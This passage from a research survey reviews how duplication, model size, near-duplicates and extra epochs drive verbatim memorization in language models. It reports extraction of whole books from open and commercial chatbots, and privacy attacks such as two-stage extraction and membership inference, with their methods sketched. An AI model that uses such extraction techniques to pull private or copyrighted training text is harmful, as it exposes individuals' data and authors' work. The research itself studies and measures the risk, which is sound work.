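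Lee and colleagues also found copying by a model trained on data other than C4. They searched 200,000 texts written by GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model trained on an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, and found that more than 5 percent of the tokens were in 50-token matches with its training data. These percentages are dated, since they describe small models from 2021. Later work has had to determine how copying depends on the number of copies, and whether the copies cause it.

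### Copies, model size and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues sorted passages by how many times each occurred in the Pile, whereas Lee and colleagues compared whole corpora. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. For each passage length from 50 to 500 tokens, they drew 1,000 passages from each narrow range of copy counts, about 500,000 in all. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and counted the passage as extractable if greedy decoding produced those 50 exactly.

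The share of extractable passages rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. On such a curve, going from 10 copies to 100 adds as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000. Passages with only a few copies were rarely extractable, but some were. In unprompted output, copying increases more than proportionally with the number of copies.

Model size had a similar effect. A model ten times larger completed an additional 19 percent of the passages, or nearly 6 percentage points per doubling. Longer prompts also helped. The largest model completed 33 percent of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after a 450-token prompt. These shares are high because the sample was designed to contain a disproportionate amount of repeated text. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model completed about 7 percent of passages, even after a 950-token prompt.

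Carlini and colleagues then applied the test to the three models from the 2021 experiment. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained on the original corpus completed 3.6 percent and the model trained without exact repeats completed 1.2 percent. Deduplication helped for passages with up to about 100 copies. Above that it made no difference, and passages with at least 408 copies were the most extractable, probably because the filters had missed some near-duplicates.

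Deduplication cut copying threefold in the continuation test, compared with tenfold in free writing. When a model writes freely, it tends to reproduce the text it saw most often in training, which is also the text that deduplication reduces most, while a continuation test gives every passage equal weight.

Later experiments also support the finding that memorization increases with the number of copies and model size, but they show that longer prompts increase copying only in some conditions. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on educational web pages and excerpts from old books. When the prompt began exactly where the excerpt had begun in training, short prompts produced the most copying, and lengthening them reduced copying in the smaller models. Copying fell sharply when the prompt started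 even 64 tokens further in, and longer prompts increased copying only with these later starts. An audit that tests passages from one position can therefore badly misjudge how much a model has memorized.

### Why repeated updates favour copying

The earlier example had ten identical pages about Ana. When the model trains on the first page, it already predicts the common words well, so most of the loss is on her name, her dates and any unusual phrases. The update makes each of these tokens more likely after the exact words that precede it. Thousands of updates on other pages follow, and some of them undo part of this change by making different words more likely in similar contexts. Training on the second copy then makes the same tokens more likely after the same words again.

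Training on Ben's ten pages also raises the probability of his birthplace. But each page states it in a different sentence, so all ten updates reinforce the fact without reinforcing any one sentence ten times.

Eichin and colleagues measured these pushes in Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved intermediate versions. The effect of one update on the loss for a text x is

$$\Delta \ell(x) = -\,\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\;\lVert u\rVert\;\cos\big(\Phi(x),u\big)$$

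where Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged over the step, and u is the change that the update subtracts from the parameters. The loss falls if the cosine, or alignment, is positive and rises if it is negative.

The team compared 32 memorized sequences with more than five copies, 32 memorized sequences with five or fewer, and two control groups of the same size that the model had not memorized. In the model with 1 billion parameters, a memorized sequence with many copies had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with the update from its own occurrence. The figure was about 0.25 for memorized sequences with few copies and 0.18 for the controls. (It is below 1 even for a text's own update because the optimizer rescales the change to each parameter.)

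The two memorized groups differed in how updates from the rest of the corpus affected them. From early in training until the end, these updates weakened the memorization of sequences with many copies, and each new copy had to restore it. The memorized sequences with few copies had close to zero alignment with other updates, so training hardly disturbed them and the effect of a few exposures lasted. The weakening was smaller in larger models, which also helps explain the effect of model size.

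Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates from saved versions of the models, leaving out one term of the optimizer and estimating another, so the exact values are uncertain. But Wei and colleagues observed the same kind of erosion directly: when they inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed signs of having memorized them. Inserting the same texts only in the last quarter produced more copying than spreading them across training.

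If copies repair and strengthen the same predictions, their effects should add up. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports a test of this on 85 passages with GPT-2, an older model. With eight exact copies already in the training data, a ninth lowered the loss by another 0.08 per token on average. Over a 50-token passage, this reduction adds up to 4, which makes the passage about 55 (e⁴) times as likely.

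Developers can also try to block copying without removing duplicates, by leaving some tokens of each text out of the training loss. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained this way, using a method called goldfish loss. The models' recall of book passages that the developers had planted in the training data stayed at the level expected for unrelated text. The effect of the number of copies on memorization therefore depends on the training objective.

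### Is repeated text simply easier?

The link between the number of copies and verbatim output has another possible explanation. Text that publishers repeat often is frequently formulaic, so a model might complete a software licence because licences are predictable, without having memorized it. Carlini and colleagues found an example with T5, a family of models that learns by filling in missing text. T5 completed passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. The team read the passages and found that those in the lower range were mostly whitespace.

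GPT-2, which was trained on different web text, completed about 6 percent of the passages when given the same prompts, against 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-Neo's success must therefore come from having trained on the Pile. If anything, 6 percent overstates how much of the text a model can guess without having seen it, because GPT-2 may have seen some of the same licences and quotations. The comparison doesn't prove that repetition causes memorization, since widely repeated passages might share some other property that makes them easier to memorize.

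Randomly choosing which passages get 1 copy and which get 256 makes the two groups equally easy to memorize on average. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned book passages, biographies, chats and test questions to have 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, using only some of these values for smaller collections. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the copy counts were accurate. The inserted texts made up less than 0.1 percent of the training tokens. Memorization rose with the number of copies for nearly every kind of text. The larger model needed fewer copies to memorize a text, and a given number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus.

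Xu and colleagues also chose excerpts at random, 500 for each exposure count from 1 to 128. The table shows the longest continuation each model reproduced without error after a 50-token prompt. The number in brackets is how many excerpts the model reproduced at that length.

| Exposures | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
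| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

Below 8 exposures, no model reproduced even 50 tokens. At 128 exposures, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens, nearly the full length, of about half the excerpts. The number of excerpts it reproduced rose from 2 at 16 exposures to 46 at 32. These results show that repeating a text in training causes models to reproduce it, and that the first few copies have little effect for long passages of ordinary prose.

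### When copies are not quite repeats

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, varied what the model has to do with each copy. In ordinary left-to-right training, every copy of a passage poses the same series of predictions. In fill-in-the-middle training, which is common for models that write code, the training program cuts a span out of the text and puts it at the end, so the model learns to produce the span from the words on both sides of the gap. The cut falls in a different place each time. Ten copies then become ten slightly different exercises.

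The two researchers trained a pair of 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens each, 5 percent of them from book excerpts. They sorted 33,720 excerpts into 12 groups, which the models saw between 1 and 128 times. To rule out differences in difficulty, they first measured each excerpt's perplexity with a model trained only on web text and balanced the groups so that each averaged 36.9. At ten spots in each excerpt, they then gave the models 100 tokens and computed the probability of the next 32. They counted a span as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 81 percent per token.

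Out of about 337,000 spans, the left-to-right model had memorized 3,279 by this standard and the fill-in-the-middle model 2,230. Both totals are low partly because most of the spots tested were in the middle of an excerpt, and the models recalled openings much better. Extraction from the left-to-right model flattened out as exposures increased, in line with the logarithmic curve reported in 2022. Extraction from the fill-in-the-middle model stayed very low at first, then grew roughly linearly and overtook the other model's at 128 exposures. With longer spans, the fill-in-the-middle model needed more exposures to catch up.

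The logarithmic curve describes left-to-right training and is not a general law. Varying the training task between repetitions slowed the rise in copying at low counts, which fits the explanation that repeated identical updates cause memorization, but it did not prevent the copying of heavily repeated text.

### Predicting what a model will copy

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (November 2026) asked in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* how well copy counts identify the passages a model will memorize, compared with other clues. They fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources. A sequence counted as memorized if the model could produce its second 50 tokens from its first 50. They set aside any sequence the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

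They then trained classifiers to predict the outcome from information available beforehand. The table shows how well the classifiers ranked the sequences for Pythia 1.4B using three kinds of information, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Source of text | Duplicate counts and compressibility | Loss before fine-tuning | Gradients before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.676 | 0.979 | 0.987 |
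| Books | 0.888 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Mathematics | 0.912 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| Code | 0.855 | 0.935 | 0.953 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.960 | 0.791 | 0.765 |
| Emails | 0.880 | 0.956 | 0.970 |

The number of duplicates was the best predictor of memorization for conversations, where people repeatedly paste the same templates, but a poor one for web pages. The model memorized only 0.015 percent of web-page sequences, mostly ones it already predicted well or could learn quickly. Memorization therefore depends on ease of learning as well as repetition.

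Among equally learnable sequences, those with repeated parts are more likely to be memorized. Borkar and colleagues compared memorized sequences with others that started at nearly the same loss and whose loss fell by nearly the same amount after one training step. For each sequence, they counted how often the eight-token runs in its second half occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among slowly learned code sequences, the median count was about 9,700 for memorized ones and 229 for the rest. Emails showed the reverse, apparently because so many share headers and disclaimers, but when the runs were 32 tokens long, the memorized emails had more overlap.

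The study's results also cast doubt on the 2022 curve for model size. Across five models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a power law fit the share of memorized sequences better than a logarithm did. A model ten times larger memorized about 2.5 times as many conversations and 6.8 times as many web sequences. The models were fine-tuned and came in only five sizes, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier one for pretraining, but it is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating the logarithmic curve to much larger models.

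Finally, the team removed the 10 percent of sequences that the classifier ranked as most likely to be memorized and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model again. The share of code sequences the model memorized fell from 3.72 to 1.87 percent, while removing a random 10 percent left it at 3.65 percent. For web pages, the share fell from 0.039 percent to zero when the team removed the top-ranked sequences. To prevent copying, a developer would therefore have to remove some text that no duplicate filter would flag.

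## Verbatim memorization that remains after deduplication

Deduplication greatly reduced copying in Lee and colleagues' models but did not end it. The filters may have missed copies that differ by a few words. Training for more than one epoch may have reintroduced some of the repetition that the filters removed. Models may also memorize some passages after seeing them only once or twice. Each explanation has some evidence behind it, and missed near-duplicates have the strongest.

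### How much a near-duplicate counts

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much altered copies of a sequence contribute to its memorization compared with exact copies. They had a language model write 200 sequences of 100 tokens and randomly chose which ones to add to a collection of 100 public-domain books. They inserted each chosen sequence into a book ten times, once unchanged and nine times with changes. They then trained existing models on the books for one epoch and used membership inference to rank all 200 original sequences. The detection score is the probability that an inserted sequence ranks above one that was left out, so 0.5 is chance.

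They also trained models on books with different numbers of exact copies, and looked up how many exact copies, ν, gave the same score as the mixed set of ten. The value of one near-duplicate, measured in exact copies, is

$$\rho=\frac{\nu-1}{10-1}$$

Subtracting 1 removes the original that every set contains. In one run, the original plus nine near-duplicates, each with ten tokens replaced, scored as well as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ = 5.36/9, or about 0.6. The table shows averages over five runs for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

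| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | Detection score | Value of one near-duplicate (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

Shilov and colleagues report that a near-duplicate can count for as much as 0.8 of an exact copy. They found similar curves for Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Across the four models, a near-duplicate with ten tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

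Other edits also preserved much of the effect. With one random token inserted after every 20 tokens, a near-duplicate still counted for 0.83, and with ten, it counted for 0.70. Scattering the same 20-token pieces separately through the books gave only 0.48, so the models must have connected the pieces across the inserted tokens. Changing the order reduced the value more, to about 0.53 when the team shuffled short pieces until a tenth of all token pairs were in the wrong order.

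Such edits affect duplicate filters far more than they affect memorization. If each token is roughly a word, five evenly spaced replacements in every 100 tokens lower the Jaccard index of two documents to about 0.6. Lee and colleagues' MinHash settings match such a pair only 1.6 percent of the time, yet each near-duplicate adds 0.78 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Ten replacements lower the index to about 0.33, where a match is practically impossible. Edited copies can just as easily evade a filter that removes exact repeats of 50 tokens, because two edits, at the 34th and 67th tokens of a 100-token passage, leave no run of 50 intact.

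Shilov and colleagues also tested copying directly. They gave models the first 50 tokens of each sequence and scored how closely the output matched the real continuation, with 1 meaning identical. GPT-Neo 2.7B averaged 0.11 after training on one copy, 0.20 after training on one copy plus nine near-duplicates with ten tokens replaced in each, and 0.34 after training on ten exact copies. Near-duplicates therefore make copying more likely too. But even ten exact copies produced only five perfect continuations out of 100, so the scores reflect partial recall more than verbatim recitation.

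### Near-duplicates in a deduplicated corpus

Shilov and colleagues searched for repeated passages in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had compared whole documents to find duplicates and had removed 49.6 percent of the original bytes. More than 700,000 sequences of 100 tokens still occurred at least 1,000 times each, typically inside documents that otherwise differed.

The team picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, scanned 5 percent of the corpus for similar text and scaled the counts up to the full corpus. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 further near-duplicates within 14 token edits. Within 50 edits, the average total, including exact copies, was over 25,000. The near-duplicates included Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow a single template with the name and a few details changed, software licences with small differences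 in formatting, and nearly identical excerpts from books.

Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would eliminate many near-duplicates, but each sequence would still have about 2,500 within 20 edits and about 6,000 within 30. When the team inserted real near-duplicates from SlimPajama into the books, those with 21 to 30 edits had a value of 0.67, well above the 0.40 for those with 25 artificial replacements. This is probably because real edits cluster in a name or a date and leave longer stretches unchanged.

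The team measured ρ with nine near-duplicates at a time, and the thousandth may add much less than the first, so multiplying these values by the counts does not show that each sequence has the equivalent of thousands of extra exact copies. They also chose sequences that the corpus repeats heavily, and did not expect a random sequence to have many near-duplicates. The results still explain why heavily repeated passages survive filtering, and they fit Carlini and colleagues' finding that deduplication stopped helping above about 100 copies.

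### Wording or meaning?

Near-duplicates usually share both meaning and wording, and either could cause the effect. Shilov and colleagues tried to separate the two by varying the replacement words. With ten tokens replaced, a near-duplicate counted for 0.54 of an exact duplicate if the new tokens were random and 0.65 if they fitted the context. With 15 fitting replacements, it counted for 0.52. Making the replacements fit therefore increased memorization less than keeping five more of the original tokens.

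This test is rough, because a word can fit a sentence perfectly and still change its meaning, as when one town replaces another. Paraphrases test meaning more directly. The team used three language models to reword each sequence in nine ways and used the results as the near-duplicates.

| Near-duplicates | Value (ρ) | Average number of four-token runs shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 8 |
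| Paraphrases by Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 16 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 29 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 | 42 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 | 53 |

Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more to memorization. Sequences with 15 random tokens, which distort the meaning badly, contributed more than any of the paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization mostly follows wording and that meaning has a limited role. Meaning may still have some effect, since GPT-4o's paraphrases contributed as much as sequences with 20 random tokens while sharing fewer runs of text with the original. But the overlap varied widely among paraphrases, and a few that were almost verbatim could account for the difference.

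Kazdan and colleagues found that a text and its translation produced more similar gradients in more capable models than in weaker ones. This does not contradict the finding about ρ, because a gradient reflects everything a model could learn from a text, including its topic and facts, whereas ρ measures only how much better the model knows one particular string of tokens. A translation can teach a model much of the same content and still do little to help it memorize the original's exact words.

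The two teams also used models of different sizes. Shilov and colleagues briefly trained existing models of at most 2.7 billion parameters, and they caution that this setup may lead them to underestimate memorization by meaning. The gradient results suggest that paraphrases might contribute more to memorization in a larger model trained from scratch, but neither team measured ρ in such a model.

### Extra passes over the corpus

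Repeated epochs train a model on the same text again, just as duplicates do, so they can undo deduplication. The Pythia models include one set trained on the Pile and another trained on a deduplicated version. The second set went through its smaller corpus about 1.5 times, so it was trained on about half of that text twice.

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) prompted both sets of models with the first 32 tokens of sequences from their training data and checked whether the models reproduced the next 32 exactly. The largest model trained on the original Pile, with 12 billion parameters, had memorized 1.62 percent of its training sequences. The models trained on deduplicated data had memorized only slightly less, and the researchers suggest that these models' extra half epoch of training may have offset the benefit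 of deduplication.

Some of the decrease should come from the way memorized sequences are counted. If a model memorizes a licence that occurs 1,000 times in its corpus, the licence can contribute as many as 1,000 sequences to the memorized share, but only one if the corpus keeps a single copy. The share would then fall even if both models had memorized the licence equally well. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that deduplication made the Pythia models memorize less.

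The extra half epoch is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a full second epoch raised copying by 40 percent in the model trained without near-duplicate documents and by 22 percent in the one trained without exact repeats. Increases of that size would offset only a small part of a tenfold reduction. Two thirds of the way through training, a deduplicated Pythia model had seen each text about once, so testing the version saved at that point would help show how much the extra half epoch contributed.

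Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared the same two sets of models by having each model generate a billion tokens and searching the output for 50-token runs that matched existing training corpora. They used how often matches recurred to estimate the total number of different matches each model could produce.

| Model | Share of output copied | Different 50-token sequences found | Estimated total |
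|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

Nasr and colleagues report that deduplication slightly reduced the total amount of extractable text but increased the rate at which the models emitted it. The rate clearly rose, by 28 percent for the smaller model and 9 percent for the larger. The reduction in the total is less convincing, at an estimated 5 percent for the smaller model and only 190 sequences out of 6.8 million for the larger. The team also says its estimates of the total are far too low. When they had another model, GPT-Neo 6B, write 500 times as much text, they found over 30 million different sequences, nearly ten times the number predicted from the first billion tokens. It is safer to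 say that deduplication made no visible difference to the total.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in the total to deduplication that was too coarse, but they don't explain the higher emission rate. The extra half epoch could have contributed to the higher rate by giving the deduplicated models more training on the text that remained.

Results for two other models in the same study support this explanation. Falcon 7B trained largely on RefinedWeb, whose developers removed near-duplicate documents and repeated passages. Only 0.069 percent of its output was copied sequences, compared with 1.438 percent for a RedPajama model of the same size. Deduplicating the RedPajama corpus to create SlimPajama showed that about half of its text was redundant. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the twentyfold gap does not measure the effect of deduplication alone. Falcon's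 low figure is unlikely to result from missed copies, because the reference text searched for matches included a large part of RefinedWeb.

Training for enough epochs does increase memorization. Nasr and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on parts of C4 for varying numbers of epochs, and they could extract a larger share of the training text from the models trained for more epochs. This matters for developers who repeat their best pages after deduplicating. Olmo 3's developers repeated some pages up to seven times, just below the eight exposures at which Xu and colleagues' largest model began to reproduce 50-token passages.

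### Text seen only once

Even with perfect deduplication and a single epoch, a model sees every text once. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) asked whether seeing a text once can be enough to memorize it. They studied Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, both trained on deduplicated data, and chose sequences from early in training that a compression program could not shrink by more than a fifth. This excluded lists of numbers and other simple patterns.

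The team gave successive saved versions of each model 32 tokens from a sequence and counted the edits needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the real ones. For the vast majority of sequences, the output stayed far from the original throughout. The models reproduced a few sequences almost perfectly long after seeing them. For these, the number of edits rose about as often as it fell from one saved version to the next, with no overall trend.

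Some sequences that needed more than 50 edits at training step 10,000 needed fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not trained on them again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They argue that the information was already in the parameters and that later training only hid or exposed it. To test this, they made small random changes to the earlier version's parameters 200 times and kept the best result for each sequence. This recovered many latent sequences, but not sequences that the model never reproduced during training or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model did not reliably recover the latent sequences.

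The controls provide good evidence that recall can return without new training on the same sequence, but weaker evidence that one exposure created the memory. The team treated another training example as a repeat if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with the target, and reran the analysis without such cases. This check would miss near-duplicates with an edit every 25 tokens, and Shilov and colleagues' figures suggest that each of these would contribute more than three quarters as much to memorization as an exact copy.

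At least some of the sequences that Duan and colleagues count as seen "once" probably had close variants in the corpus. One of their printed examples is an automatic reply in a chat channel for the Ubuntu operating system, telling a user in Spanish where to find help in that language. Programs send such replies often. At a later step, the model added an instruction for joining the channel that was not in the original, as if it had learned another version of the same message. Another example is a website's disclaimer about product claims, a kind of text that sites adapt from one another.

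Experiments that control the number of exposures suggest that models rarely recite ordinary prose after seeing it once, but the experiments cannot rule it out. Xu and colleagues had 500 excerpts for each exposure count. If a model memorized one excerpt in 1,000 after one exposure, a sample of that size would contain no memorized excerpts about 61 percent of the time. At the same one-in-1,000 rate, a corpus with a billion passages that each appear once would contain a million that the model could recite.

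Latent memories also make testing harder, because a model that fails to continue a private message may still be able to after further training. Duan and colleagues found that the models had a much lower loss on latent sequences than on ones they had not memorized, so a developer can look for latent memories by checking the loss as well as the output.

### Whole books

The most striking cases of remaining memorization involve well-known books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports tests of 14 models with public parameters on 200 books. The researchers measured how much of each book lies in 50-token passages that a model will reproduce with at least a chosen probability when prompted with the preceding text. The table uses 1 percent as the minimum probability.

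| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 25.5% | 0.40% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.27% | 0.34% |

Passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce with a probability of at least 50 percent still covered 43 percent of the Harry Potter book. The researchers also obtained a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from this model. It had memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost completely as well, but little of most other books, such as *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. On average, it had memorized only about 0.6 percent of the sequences in Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 books from which the researchers drew their sample.

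Commercial chatbots can reproduce books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. Counting only matching blocks of at least 100 words, the tests recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not directly comparable. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure is weak evidence of how much it had memorized.

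Ahmed and colleagues also recovered more than 94 percent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As with the open models, these were exceptions. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, chosen mainly because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them well, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended.

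The companies have not published their training data, so nobody outside them can count the copies behind these results. Among open models, Llama 3.1 70B memorized far more of the Harry Potter book than Llama 1 65B, although they are similar in size and both trained on Books3. Little of *Sandman Slim*, which is also in Books3, was memorized. Model size and inclusion in Books3 cannot explain these differences, but more exposures to the famous book, through extra copies, excerpts or repeated epochs, would. Controlled experiments support this explanation. Xu and colleagues' model with 8 billion parameters needed 128 exposures to reproduce about half of its long excerpts. A model with 70 billion parameters should need fewer, but probably more than one.

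Short quotations on websites are unlikely to be enough for a model to memorize large parts of a book. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only four small parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These seem to be famous quotations also found in many other sources, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

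If extra copies were the cause, deduplication across all of a developer's sources could have prevented much of this memorization. Comparing whole documents would match two files of the same novel, even if an American edition had changed some British words. Removing repeated passages would catch long excerpts on other sites, but it would miss quotations shorter than the filter's threshold and excerpts with frequent small changes. Shilov and colleagues found that those still add to what the model memorizes.

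Deduplication would also normally keep one complete copy of the novel, and a developer who considers books high-quality text may train on that copy several times. To keep a model from reciting a particular book, the developer can exclude the book or, as the developers of Apertus did, leave some of its tokens out of the training loss.

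## Privacy leakage: who is protected when copies are removed

A model does little harm by copying a software licence, but it can expose a private email in the same way. It can also expose someone without reproducing any training text. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, distinguish three attacks. In extraction, an attacker gets the model to reproduce text from its training data. Membership inference, which researchers also use to measure memorization, reveals only that a text was in the training data, but that alone can be harmful. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis. In attribute inference, an attacker who already knows something about a person uses the model to find out more.

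Deduplication affects these harms differently. Suppose each page about Ana, Ben or Chloe also gives that person's home address. Ana has ten identical pages, Ben has ten pages that are worded differently, and Chloe has one page. The table shows the changes one would expect from removing near-duplicates.

| Harm | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recites a page | Much less likely | No change, already unlikely | No change, already unlikely |
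| An attacker detects that a page was in the training data | Harder | No change | No change |
| The model gives the address when asked | Less likely, because ten mentions become one | No change, ten mentions remain | No change, one mention remains |

### Reciting a private text

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied a two-stage extraction attack. The attacker has the model generate a large amount of text, then uses membership scores to pick out the passages that probably come from the training data. The researchers tested the attack on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on C4 or on OpenWebText, a smaller web corpus. They counted how often each generated 100-character sequence occurred in the training data.

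On average, the models generated a sequence with 10 copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. If output were proportional to the number of copies, the ratio would be 10. The same steep rise appeared with other model sizes, sequence lengths and sampling methods. The models rarely generated text that had only one copy. By this average, reducing Ana's ten pages to one would make the model about a thousand times less likely to write out a passage from her page unprompted.

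These copy counts arose naturally, so heavily repeated text may also have been easier to learn. The team therefore compared two of Lee and colleagues' models, one trained on the original C4 and the other on C4 without exact repeats. They generated a million samples from each model and counted the distinct 400-character training sequences in the output. They then tested how well three membership scores separated copied sequences from new ones. A detection score of 0.5 again means chance performance.

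| Measure | Original C4 | Exact repeats removed |
|---|---|---|
| Different training sequences generated | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| Detection score, compression | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Detection score, lowercase | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Detection score, reference model | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The deduplicated model emitted about 20 times less training text. Lee and colleagues had found a smaller drop, roughly tenfold, in the share of copied tokens. Two of the three membership scores also became much weaker.

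Each score divides a measure of how hard a text should be to predict by the model's perplexity on it, so a high ratio means that the model predicts the text better than expected. The compression score uses the length of the text after compression, and the lowercase score uses the model's own perplexity on the text without capitals. The reference-model score uses another language model's perplexity, and deduplication barely affected how well this score worked. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few texts a deduplicated model still reproduces may be unusual, which would make them easier to recognize. They also note that the reference-model score approximates counterfactual memorization, which is how much training on a text changes a model's predictions of it. Deduplication greatly reduced how much the model leaked, but an attacker with a good reference model could recognize the remaining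 leaks almost as well as before.

### Detecting that a text was in the training data

Kandpal and colleagues also sorted generated sequences by copy count. Detection scores reached 0.90 for sequences with many copies, but all three scores were close to chance for sequences with one copy.

An average close to chance can hide a few texts that are easy to detect. For example, a method that recognized a tenth of the texts perfectly and guessed on the rest would have a detection score of only 0.55. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the reference-model score identified up to 60 percent of heavily repeated sequences and 10 percent of those with one copy, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The model generated all these sequences itself, so they are not a random sample of text with one copy.

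The Hubble models allow a cleaner test because Wei and colleagues assigned the copy counts at random. The eight core models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model and corpus size, one model was trained on the plain corpus and another on the same corpus with the inserted texts. Texts assigned zero insertions serve as the non-members. The table gives loss-based detection scores for the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

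| Copies | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The large model trained without any insertions scored 0.52 on the book passages in the one-copy group, so the 0.54 in the table is barely above what random differences between passages would produce. A more elaborate score did slightly better on single copies, reaching 0.57 for biographies. If the results for these biographies hold for Ana's page, cutting ten copies to one would lower her score from between 0.65 and 0.90 to about 0.54, the same as Chloe's is now.

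The effect of duplication is harder to test on text that researchers did not plant, because common sentences also differ from rare ones in other ways. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used a public index to count exact copies of sentences from six classic novels in the training corpora of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. The comparison sentences, which were not in the corpora, were mostly the same sentences with one word changed. For an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters, the detection score was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999. The intervals around these scores overlap heavily, so the differences may be noise, but the scores do not appear to rise with the number of copies. Twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, scored 0.83.

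Even the scores above 0.5 may not reflect memory. The models scored the original sentence above its edited version by about the same margin whether the corpus had one copy or a hundred, which suggests that the margin came from the novelist's choice of word. To control for this, Nik Khah tested an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model of similar size on the same sentences and checked whether the family trained on more copies of a sentence predicted it better. Within each novel, the rank correlation was only −0.08 for the models with about 7 billion parameters, which explains less than 1 percent of the variation.

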